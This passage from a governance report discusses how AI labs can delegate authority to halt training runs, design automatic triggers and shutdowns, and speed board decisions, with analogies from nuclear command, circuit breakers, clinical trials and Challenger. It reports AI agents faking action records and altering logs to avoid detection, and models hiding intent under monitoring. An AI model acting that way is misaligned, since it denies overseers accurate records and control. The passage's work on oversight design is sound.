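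Other documents add limits. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a February 1957 draft, restricted commanders to the necessary military targets and the necessary size and number of weapons, and required them to tell the president immediately. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, one provision for the head of the bomber force applied only if prescribed procedures had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and he could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Requiring both conditions makes a mistake less likely, as requiring two reviewers does, but a single failure in the warning and communications network might have made both appear true.

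The instructions still left commanders dangerous latitude because, as Burr notes, they mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet-led troops had overrun those forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority.

No commander ever used this authority, but that is weak evidence that the limits worked, because the attacks that would have activated it never came. The documents are more useful as an example of careful drafting for a decision that nobody can undo.

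Eisenhower also kept the instructions secret. Only six or seven commanders were to read them, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secrecy made sense for a power that Eisenhower hoped nobody would use, but everyone in the company should know about a power to halt, because an engineer on a night shift can't use it without knowing it exists.

### What to write into a delegation

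The scope should list what the person may and may not stop. For example, the on-call safety engineer may halt any training run or test on the research clusters, but not a service that customers use. The scope should also set a standard of evidence, such as reasonable suspicion that a model has reached a system it was not meant to reach. With a vague phrase like "in an emergency", the engineer would have to decide during the incident whether it qualifies. The scope should also make clear that the engineer can act alone, and that a problem on another team's system is a good enough reason to act.

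Any authority that would be dangerous in the wrong hands should have a time limit. Eisenhower's commanders lost their delegated authority once they could reach him, and someone who can order a pause might hold that power only until an executive joins the call. The authority to halt a single run does not need to lapse this way. If it did, an engineer who saw a second problem an hour later would have to ask permission. Each delegation should also have an expiry date, perhaps a year away, so that someone has to check whether the people and systems it lists are still in place.

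Deputies need to be listed by name, in order, with phone numbers that work at night. An entry such as "the head of security or a delegate" leaves someone to find out who the delegate is. Deputies should not travel together, and should preferably come from different teams, because people who do the same job tend to miss the same things.

The engineer's duty to report starts after they act, because having to report first and wait for an answer would be another form of sign-off. The report can be three lines covering what they stopped, what they saw and what is still running. Decisions to let a run continue after an alert should go into the same log. OpenAI's on-call staff made such a decision on 27 June, and a note about it might have changed the minds of the leaders who later approved the restart.

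Staff must be able to halt a run by mistake without being punished. If either of two people can stop a run and the figures in the table hold, about 18 of every 23 halts will be of harmless runs. A company that disciplined people for these halts would punish nearly four in five uses of a system that was working as intended, and its staff would soon stop halting anything. A written promise helps, but people will also watch what happens to the first colleague who gets it wrong. Aghion and Tirole suggest that superiors can encourage initiative by building a reputation for overruling subordinates only when it matters. Executives can start by thanking the first person who halts a harmless run and charging the lost computer time to a central budget instead of that person's team.

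## Setting triggers that act without a fresh decision

An engineer with the authority to halt a run still has to decide whether to use it, possibly in the middle of the night while the run's owner insists that the alert means nothing. A trigger settles this beforehand by fixing both a condition and the action that follows once it is met.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger needs an observable measure, a threshold, an action, and a person or machine to carry it out. It also needs rules for overriding it and for restarting. The table compares two real triggers: the trading halt that US stock exchanges impose when share prices fall sharply, and the monitoring rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

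| Part | US stock-market halt, first level | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous close | Signs that a model has crossed a critical security boundary |
| Threshold | 7 per cent | A "likely" violation |
| Action | Stop trading in all US shares for 15 minutes | Pause the activity |
| Who carries it out | The exchanges | The safety, security and research teams |
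| Override | None | The same teams, if they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Restart | Automatic after 15 minutes | Not stated |

Deciding that a violation is "likely" takes judgement, unlike calculating whether the index has fallen 7 per cent, although at OpenAI the monitoring system makes that judgement instead of a person. The missing restart rule matters more for sign-off. If every restart needs an executive's approval, each false alarm adds to the work that the trigger was meant to reduce. A restart rule could let named senior staff resume a run once they have shown that the alert was false, so that only real breaches go to executives.

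Triggers let approvers deliberate before a crisis, when they have more time. Suppose executives spend 12 hours agreeing on when staff must stop a run, and the trigger then fires 100 times in a year. Judging each case individually, at 90 minutes each, would take 150 hours, and many requests would arrive at bad times. Executives may also choose a fairer threshold when they don't yet know whose project it will stop.

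People have to write triggers before they know the details of the case, so they must guess which dangers will matter, and a danger that nobody foresaw will not set off a trigger. Triggers therefore work best for dangers that take a recognisable form and for actions that staff can easily undo, such as halting a run.

Some triggers work over weeks instead of minutes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, even if the company never plans to release it. After OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might have reached that level for hacking, it required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, not only in training and tests. But people have to interpret the test results, so somebody still had to decide that the threshold might have been met, and that decision can become a bottleneck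 too. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI who had classified the models in the Hugging Face incident, at what level and on what date, and his letter to the company's chief executive listed the question as still unanswered (Casar, 2026).

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

Under OpenAI's August rule, responders must pause a run unless they have conclusive evidence that the alert is false. Without the rule, responders who are unsure can let the run continue while they investigate.

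It is unclear whether the rule would have stopped the hacking test on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that it could continue despite an alert. Agents were using an improvised message board, so staff could not have cleared the alert if a false positive means that no model crossed a boundary. They could have cleared it in good faith if an innocent-sounding explanation is enough. A company that copies the rule should use the first definition.

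News reports made the rule sound faster and stricter than it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a single 30-minute window, but OpenAI gave two. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up concerning activity, and responders then have another 30 minutes to clear the most urgent alerts. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour without anyone breaking the rule. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that responders are "required" to pause, but OpenAI's word is "expected", which gives a junior engineer less support against an angry research director.

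The rule also depends on somebody answering the page. If all three teams miss it, the run continues even though nobody has cleared the alert. A stronger version would stop the run automatically after 30 minutes unless a named person had cleared the alert.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers. That includes all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A team short of computing power therefore has a reason to want less monitoring. Casar's letter mentions reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and says that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the reports. A trigger can't fire if its monitor is off, so losing the monitor should be a reason to stop the run.

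Trigger designers also have to consider whether a model could tamper with the measure. According to Casar, investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs to avoid detection. A trigger that relied only on those logs could have missed the activity it was meant to catch. Network traffic recorded on a separate machine would be harder to falsify.

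### Control Room and automatic shutdown

OpenAI wants shutdowns in the most serious cases to happen without human involvement. In a letter that Casar dates to 31 August, it told members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It has also described its end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) attributes that phrase to the letter, while *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) traces it to an earlier OpenAI report. Casar called OpenAI's answers insufficient, partly because it had not released the agents' logs.

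Goryachev, a consultant, points out that the time to check an alert and the time to stop an agent are separate measurements, and that most companies' plans track only one. OpenAI gives a time of 35 seconds for Control Room, its central system for stopping research jobs, but that covers only the stop. If the alert and the checks each take their full 30 minutes, Control Room accounts for about 1 per cent of the total. OpenAI is trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but this would barely shorten a dangerous run unless the decision also becomes faster.

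Control Room's larger contribution is the authority to stop a model's output without the cooperation of the team that owns the run. It stops output centrally, whether or not the researchers who wrote the job included a way to stop it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If Control Room breaks down, output from frontier research jobs also stops. This makes stopping the default and gives everyone in research a strong incentive to keep the system working.

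By November OpenAI had fully automated one response. When monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the run without waiting for them, 日本時事新聞 reports. This is a good response to automate because OpenAI no longer connects frontier training to the internet, so a model that gets there has almost certainly found a gap, and staff have little to weigh up. Someone should still confirm within a few minutes that the run has ended, since the automatic stop failed on 20 September.

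The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in Congress in July, would require developers of powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. A busy official would still have to make a fresh decision, so the shutdown wouldn't be triggered automatically, but this power could help if a company's own executives refused to stop a model.

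### What false alarms cost

Automatic action looks less attractive when most runs are harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are dangerous, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of them but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless runs. On average, it will detect 9.5 dangerous runs (10 × 0.95) and raise about 100 false alarms (9,990 × 0.01). Fewer than one alarm in eleven is real, even though the monitor classifies about 99 per cent of runs correctly.

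| Arrangement | Dangerous runs stopped, of 10 | Harmless runs stopped, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Every alarm stops the run | 9.5 | 100 |
| The same, with 99% detection | 9.9 | 100 |
| The same, with 95% detection and a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 9.5 | 10 |
| Original monitor, and staff clear 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones | 9.0 | 10 |
| Original monitor, and hurried staff clear 90% of false alarms and 30% of real ones | 6.7 | 10 |

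Cutting false alarms by 90 per cent spares 90 harmless runs, while raising detection from 95 to 99 per cent catches, on average, less than half an additional dangerous run. Careful staff can achieve nearly the same benefit as a better monitor by clearing false alarms, which is the argument for giving them a 30-minute window. The last row shows the danger of this window, because people who have cleared nine or ten consecutive false alarms may expect the next alarm to be false too.

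The burden on staff depends on how quickly the runs arrive. If the 10,000 runs arrive over a year, the monitor raises about two alarms a week. If they arrive over a week, it raises about 16 a day, and checking them at half an hour each takes almost eight hours a day, including weekends.

Under this rule, if the responder is too busy to respond within the half hour, the run pauses and the company loses research time but stays safe, whereas a dangerous run would continue if staff needed permission to stop it and the approver was too busy. After enough needless pauses, though, researchers will press for a higher threshold or quicker clearances. The company should therefore decide in advance how many needless pauses a month it will accept, and improve the monitor when the number goes above that.

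### Stock-market halts in the United States and China

American exchanges have three levels of market-wide trading halt, known as circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, trading stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

The first level took effect on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and no official had to judge whether the panic was serious enough.

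| Date in 2020 | When trading stopped | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Within minutes of the opening | −7.6% |
| 12 March | Within minutes of the opening | −9.5% |
| 16 March | Almost immediately after the opening | −12.0% |
| 18 March | Early afternoon | −5.2% |

The halts took effect as designed, and the market never reached the second level. It is harder to tell whether they calmed anyone. On three of the four days, prices closed below the level that had triggered the halt, and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without one.

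Thresholds can become outdated, as happened with an earlier version of the rule. The exchanges used to define the limits in points on the Dow Jones index instead of percentages. By 27 October 1997 share prices had risen so far that the first limit, 350 points, was a fall of only about 4.5 per cent. Trading stopped for half an hour. Less than half an hour after it resumed, the index reached the second limit, which closed the market early. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year. An AI company's thresholds could become outdated much faster, because an event that was alarming in one model may be routine a year later.

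China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016. A move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent stopped it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both limits. On 7 January it reached both again, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

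The second limit was only two percentage points beyond the first, compared with six in the United States. When trading resumed after the first halt, investors had good reason to sell before a second halt could trap them until the next day. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues found the same effect in a mathematical model of a market. Prices became more volatile as they approached the limit, which made them more likely to reach it. The rule wasn't the only possible cause of the sell-off in China, because investors were also worried about the falling currency and the imminent end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders.

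People and models at an AI company may also change their behaviour to avoid a trigger. A team that expects a pause may rush to finish its riskiest test first, or split one large run into several that each stay below the threshold. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can lead the model to hide its intent.

The automatic restart also makes sense in a stock market but would not in AI training. A market halt gives investors time to think, and 15 minutes may be enough. A security flaw will still be there after 15 minutes, so the restart rule for a training run should require evidence that somebody has fixed it. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September for frontier training runs could supply that evidence, though the company describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

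### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have to decide in advance how much evidence should stop an experiment. Large trials usually have an independent monitoring board that reviews the results at intervals, while the doctors treating the patients don't see them. The protocol, written before the first patient joins, specifies how strong the evidence of benefit or harm must be at each review to stop the trial.

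Checking accumulating data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often researchers would wrongly declare a difference for a useless treatment if they stopped as soon as a result passed the usual 5 per cent test. The rate is 5 per cent with one look and about 14 per cent with five. Trial designers therefore require stronger evidence than usual at every look, and in some designs the early looks require very strong evidence.

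Monitoring systems that check a run continuously have the same problem. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless run checked 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of setting off at least one. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent for the whole run requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 per check. A company should therefore ask for a monitor's false-alarm rate per run, not per check.

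The Women's Health Initiative, an American study of hormone treatment after the menopause, shows a stopping rule in use. One of its trials gave 16,608 women either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo and was due to last about eight and a half years. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the evidence of extra breast cancer crossed the limit the researchers had set beforehand, and an overall index showed more harm than benefit. The monitoring board recommended stopping the trial, and the women stopped taking the pills more than five weeks later, in early July.

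The rule specified when the board should act but did not carry out the action. The board advised, others decided, and the trial then had to reach thousands of participants across the country. Five weeks made little difference in a trial that had already run for years. But a rule that only leads to a recommendation would be far too slow if an AI agent had escaped its test environment.

Before restarting a run, reviewers should gather new evidence instead of relying on the numbers that stopped it, which are likely to overstate the problem. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. Where a completed trial found that a treatment cut a risk by 20 per cent, a stopped one would typically have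 found about 43 per cent. Trials tend to stop when chance has pushed the results to an extreme, and the same is likely true of runs stopped by an alert.

### Hospital emergency teams

MERIT, an Australian hospital trial, is the closest test of a trigger that people act on themselves. Patients often show warning signs before their hearts stop, so many hospitals have medical emergency teams that ward staff can call as soon as certain ones appear. The criteria for a call included a pulse below 40 or above 140 beats a minute and a systolic blood pressure below 90. Staff could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient.

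*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce these teams and 11 to continue as before. Staff at the 12 hospitals had four months of training before a six-month study period, in which they made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 at the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

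One likely reason is that staff often didn't call the team. They called for only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria and later had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The criteria were clear, the nurses had the authority to call, and help was minutes away. They may have missed the signs, preferred to ask the patient's own doctor, or worried about looking foolish.

MERIT doesn't prove that better compliance would have saved lives. The events were rarer than expected, which made a benefit harder to detect, and results improved over time in both groups of hospitals. In a later analysis of the same data, Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2009) found about two fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions for each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of calls that staff made early. That comparison was not randomised, so hospitals that called early may also have been better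 in other ways.

OpenAI's rule avoids part of this problem because software detects the danger and sends the alert. But the engineer on duty still has to pause a colleague's run, much as a nurse had to bypass a patient's own doctor. In the hospitals, a written rule and four months of training did not make bypassing the doctor routine. This is a strong argument for stopping the run automatically when the time expires, so that the engineer has to act only to keep it going.

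### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

From September 2023, Anthropic's policy contained a much larger trigger. The company committed to pause development and release if a model was about to reach one of the policy's defined levels of dangerous ability before the protections required for that level were ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment and turned some of the more demanding protections into recommendations for the whole industry.

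In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the company's reasons for changing its policy. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, and that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could bring enormous costs or a pause.

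The second argument identifies a general weakness in triggers, which is that the company bound by a trigger may also judge whether it has been met. The exchange that stops trading when the index falls 7 per cent doesn't decide whether it has fallen that far, whereas Anthropic ran and interpreted the tests itself and would have borne the consequences. That gave it an incentive to find that the trigger hadn't been met. A company can weaken this incentive by having outsiders measure the results, but Williams and Freund report that, in Anthropic's view, no well-established organisations do broader outside reviews.

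Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, a research organisation, but gave their own views. They disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably because the new policy requires regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and because Anthropic did not lower the protections already in place. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They argue that a company that leaves in place a promise it will not honour will have to find an excuse when the time comes, and that it is better to be honest about the limits.

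Critics reply that a commitment is worth little if the company loosens it once it becomes expensive. Anthropic's record partly supports them. The first version of its policy let the company relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. On 14 May 2025, before it released version 3.0, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it first applied that standard to a model.

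The same episode in May 2025 also counts against the critics. Anthropic put the stricter protections in place for Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them, and preparing them had taken a lot of work, so the old trigger did cause the company to act. The later changes could also have an innocent explanation, because people learn which requirements are practical only by trying to meet them. Outsiders can't easily tell such learning from backsliding, but it would count in a company's favour if it tightened its rules about as often as it loosened them and made changes well before a model was expected to reach the threshold.

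Both sides pay less attention to the effect on approvers. A fixed threshold settles some questions in advance, but when Anthropic replaced it with a judgement of each risk report, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to settle them each time. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic could require board sign-off before releasing models above a certain level of ability. That would make the company more accountable but add another approver.

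OpenAI could loosen its triggers in the same way. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Next Web reports that Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the August slowdown looked genuine but said its length and strength would depend on market pressure. The 30-minute rule is probably easier to keep than Anthropic's old pause commitment, because a company that follows it loses hours of computing on one run rather than its place in the industry.

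A company can make its triggers harder to weaken by deciding in advance how they can be changed. Stricter thresholds could take effect at once, and looser ones after 30 days with a written reason that all staff can read. Nobody should be able to change a threshold for a run that has already crossed it. If the threshold is wrong, the company can correct it for later runs, but the run that crossed it stays paused until it meets the restart rule.

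## Speeding up the decisions that stay with executives and boards

Delegation and triggers still leave executives and directors with the decisions that are hardest to undo, such as releasing a model, restarting training after an accident or loosening a trigger's threshold. A protocol can't give these people more hours in the day, but it can cut the time a request spends waiting for a complete file, a missing director or the next meeting. The steps run in this order:

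1. Classify the request.
2. Send a short brief in a fixed form.
3. Reach a quorum or the named deputies.
4. Decide within a set time.
5. Apply the default if the time runs out.
6. Record the reasons and any dissent.
7. Fix a date for review.

### Classifying the request

The person making a request knows most about it but has a reason to call it urgent. A duty officer who sorted every request would be more impartial but would add a step. As a compromise, the requester can choose the urgency class and the duty officer can change it afterwards, so that sorting never delays an urgent request.

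A decision's class should depend on what happens while it waits for an answer. Most releases can wait, except those that close a security hole. The time limits below are only a starting point.

| Request | Who must agree | Time limit | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend a pause past its first day | CEO or a named deputy | 4 hours | The pause continues |
| Report an incident to a regulator | One named executive or a deputy | Half the time the law allows | Staff send a short factual report |
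| Release a security fix | One executive | 12 hours | Staff switch off the affected feature |
| Restart after an accident | Two named executives | 3 days | The run stays off |
| Release a new model | Executives and a board committee | 10 working days | No release |

### What goes in the brief

A brief should fit on one page and always follow the same order, so that the approver knows where to look:

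- the decision, in a sentence the approver can answer with yes or no
- when the answer is due, and what happens without one
- the staff's recommendation, and the best argument against it in the words of someone who believes it
- what staff saw for themselves, what they heard from others and what they don't know
- how the company could undo the decision, and at what cost
- who has to carry it out, and whether they have agreed to

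A single recommendation is quick to approve, but a busy approver may sign it without scrutiny. A list of options takes more thought, but whoever writes it can steer the choice by adding bad options. Presenting a recommendation with one serious alternative mostly avoids both problems. The one-page summary may be all anyone needs to read before approving a halt or a pause, but at least one approver should still read the whole file before a release.

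### How many people should report to one leader

During an incident, executives also lose time to updates. The incident command system, which American fire services developed after the 1970 California wildfires, gives each incident one commander and each person one supervisor. Its traditional guideline is three to seven people per supervisor, ideally five. With five each, a commander can direct 30 people through two levels and 155 through three. The guideline is based more on field experience than on experiments, and federal guidance now allows other ratios because many incidents need them.

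If twelve teams each give the chief executive a ten-minute update every two hours, the updates take up the whole two hours. Updates from five team leaders would take 50 minutes, and an update from one incident commander would take ten. The commander should run the response and bring the executive only the decisions that need sign-off.

An extra layer can also filter out a crucial fact. The OpenAI leaders who let testing restart on 7 July 2026 did not know what another team had seen in May. Anyone involved in the response should therefore be able to add a note to the brief, and the commander should not be able to remove it.

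### Reaching a quorum under Delaware law

Company law rarely forces a board to be slow. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a quorum is normally a majority of the board's seats, and a majority of the directors present decides. On a board with nine seats, five directors can meet and three can carry the vote. The bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the seats, in which case two directors could decide for the whole board. Directors can meet by phone or video as long as they can all hear one another, so a group chat doesn't count as a meeting.

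Directors can also act without meeting, including by email, but only if all of them consent. Written consent is therefore convenient for routine matters but a poor choice in an emergency. The table assumes a 60 per cent chance of reaching each director within an hour, independently of the others.

| Method | Directors needed | Chance of success within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Written consent of the full board | 9 of 9 | 1% |
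| Board meeting, ordinary quorum | 5 of 9 | 73% |
| Board meeting, lowest quorum allowed | 3 of 9 | 97% |
| Committee of three | 2 of 3 | 65% |
| Committee of three with two alternates | 2 of 5 | 91% |

A small committee is harder to assemble than the full board unless the board names alternates in advance, which the law allows. A committee can consist of a single director and can have nearly all the board's powers, except over bylaws and most matters that need a shareholder vote. Its advantage is that the board can limit what it does. For example, a board could authorize a committee of two directors to order or extend a pause at any hour, but not to approve a model's release.

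The quorum depends on the number of seats, including empty ones. Delaware courts applied this rule to Farley, the last remaining director on a three-seat board, who had issued himself 25 million shares and set his own salary at $150,000 a year. The court held that he could not act at a meeting, because one director out of three was not a quorum, and that he could not act by written consent instead. A nine-seat board with four vacancies would need all five remaining directors for a quorum.

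The Delaware Code also lets directors sign a consent that takes effect when a particular event happens, provided this is within 60 days. A board could use this to order a pause that begins if a model crosses a stated threshold, even if no director can be reached at the time. But any director can cancel the arrangement by withdrawing consent before the event, and the board has to renew it every 60 days. A standing delegation to a committee or an executive is simpler, so advance consent is mainly useful where a company's rules reserve the decision to pause for the full board.

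Notice requirements can delay an emergency board meeting more than quorum requirements do. Bylaws often require a day or more of notice for a special meeting, although directors can waive it. Delaware also permits emergency bylaws for catastrophes such as wars and epidemics, but a company would be unwise to assume that a dangerous training run qualifies. These rules don't govern Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board and needs its own arrangements for urgent approvals.

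### What directors must still oversee

A board that delegates a decision still has to oversee it. Under the Caremark ruling of 1996, directors of Delaware companies breach their duties if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders seldom win such cases, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. A court would probably regard model safety as just as central to an AI company's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's.

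Directors can legally act on a short brief. They are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Rushing a decision without a reason is legally riskier. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting, without seeing the terms in writing. The court noted that no emergency had forced them to hurry.

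A company can meet both standards without slowing down much. The board should hear within a day about any decision that a deputy or committee made on its behalf, or that took effect by default. The minutes should also explain why an urgent decision could not wait.

### Time limits and the FDA's deadlines

A time limit stops a request from waiting indefinitely, but it may also lead approvers to rush. The best evidence comes from the FDA, the US drug regulator, which has worked to review deadlines since a 1992 law. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to be later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label.

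The FDA disputed the data. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said the agency had tried and failed to confirm the numbers and that its own were "considerably different", The IN VIVO Blog (2008) reported. Carpenter then published a correction. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He also extended the data through 2007, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

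| Version | Serious safety problems, drugs approved near the deadline | Serious safety problems, other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, 1993 to 2005 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |
| Corrected and extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |

The gap stayed at 10 or 11 percentage points throughout, but the ratio fell from nearly five to about two. The corrected percentages are based on small numbers, roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of disputed warnings could change them noticeably.

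*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later study of 337 drugs, took more account of differences between drugs by adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, though the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise. Approvals also bunched at the deadline. Once priority drugs had a six-month limit, one still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

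Carpenter and colleagues suspect that rushing harms whichever steps come last. At the FDA, those are wording the label and getting advice from outside experts, and drugs under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. Alternatively, it may be that difficult drugs use up all the available time and would have caused problems anyway. Part of the evidence counts against this, because the comparison group includes drugs that overran their deadlines, which were presumably difficult too.

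Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had answered Carpenter's study for the agency, co-wrote the paper. Both findings could be right, since a deadline might make the last-minute approvals worse without noticeably changing the average. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that even without an official deadline, regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that patients later suffer more harm from those drugs. None of these studies could assign drugs to deadlines at random, but together they make rushing a reasonable worry.

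For an AI company, these findings support a time limit on answering. "Not yet" should count as an answer if the approvers say what is missing. If the limit passes without an answer, the release should not go ahead, and the approvers should not be penalized for missing it. The FDA stood to lose fee income if it missed its targets, and a company would create the same pressure by ranking reviewers on how many models they clear on time. Outside review and the final settings of a model's safeguards should come early rather than in the last two days before the limit.

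Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief on research by Cohen and colleagues, proposes a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in busy periods would get a second review before the final go-ahead. A company could do the same for any release approved on the last day allowed, or just before a holiday or a rival's launch. Deadlines for deciding whether to pause are less risky, because the company can reverse a hasty pause the next morning.

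### Defaults and the launch of Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA managers held a conference call with Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. They had to decide whether Challenger could launch the next morning after a night well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff in the cold to hold back hot gas. The company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

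NASA's managers challenged the evidence, which was thin. Gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight, but also on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then changed the recommendation, although their engineers still objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

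Thiokol normally had to show before a launch that its boosters were ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of its engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that this time his side had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. They could not do so in one evening. Nobody could have proved it was safe either, because no shuttle had flown in such cold.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used pre-launch data to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 31°F was at least 13 per cent, with wide uncertainty. At 13 per cent, the shuttle flies if the rule is to launch unless engineers show that failure is more likely than not, but it stays on the ground if the rule is to wait unless managers show that the risk is below 1 per cent. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for every estimate between 1 and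 50 per cent, and most honest estimates from a hurried meeting will fall in that range.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers followed their usual procedures rather than knowingly taking a reckless gamble, and that over several years NASA had come to accept damaged seals as normal. If she is right, a better default might not have saved the crew, since managers could have sincerely believed that they had met the burden of proof. A default therefore needs a written standard of evidence that people agree on before they have a schedule to protect.

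If the deadline for a decision passes, a company can default to keeping things as they are, carrying out the staff's recommendation, or passing the request to the next deputy. Keeping things as they are is right for releases and restarts but wrong for a dangerous run that is still going. Carrying out the recommendation suits pauses and incident reports. Passing the request to a deputy is useful when neither of the first two is clearly safer, but the deputy needs a deadline too, or the request will only wait in another queue.

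Defaults also let an approver block a proposal by ignoring it, without giving a reason. The company should count lapsed requests and put a matter on the board's agenda once two requests about it have lapsed.

### Recording the reasons and setting a review date

Thiokol put its final recommendation in writing that night, and a manager signed it. The document presented its reasoning as an "engineering assessment" and did not mention that the engineers still opposed the launch. The NASA officials who gave the final go-ahead the next day never learned of the objection. Recording the dissent in a file would not have helped them, so any dissent should be sent with the decision to everyone who can still stop it.

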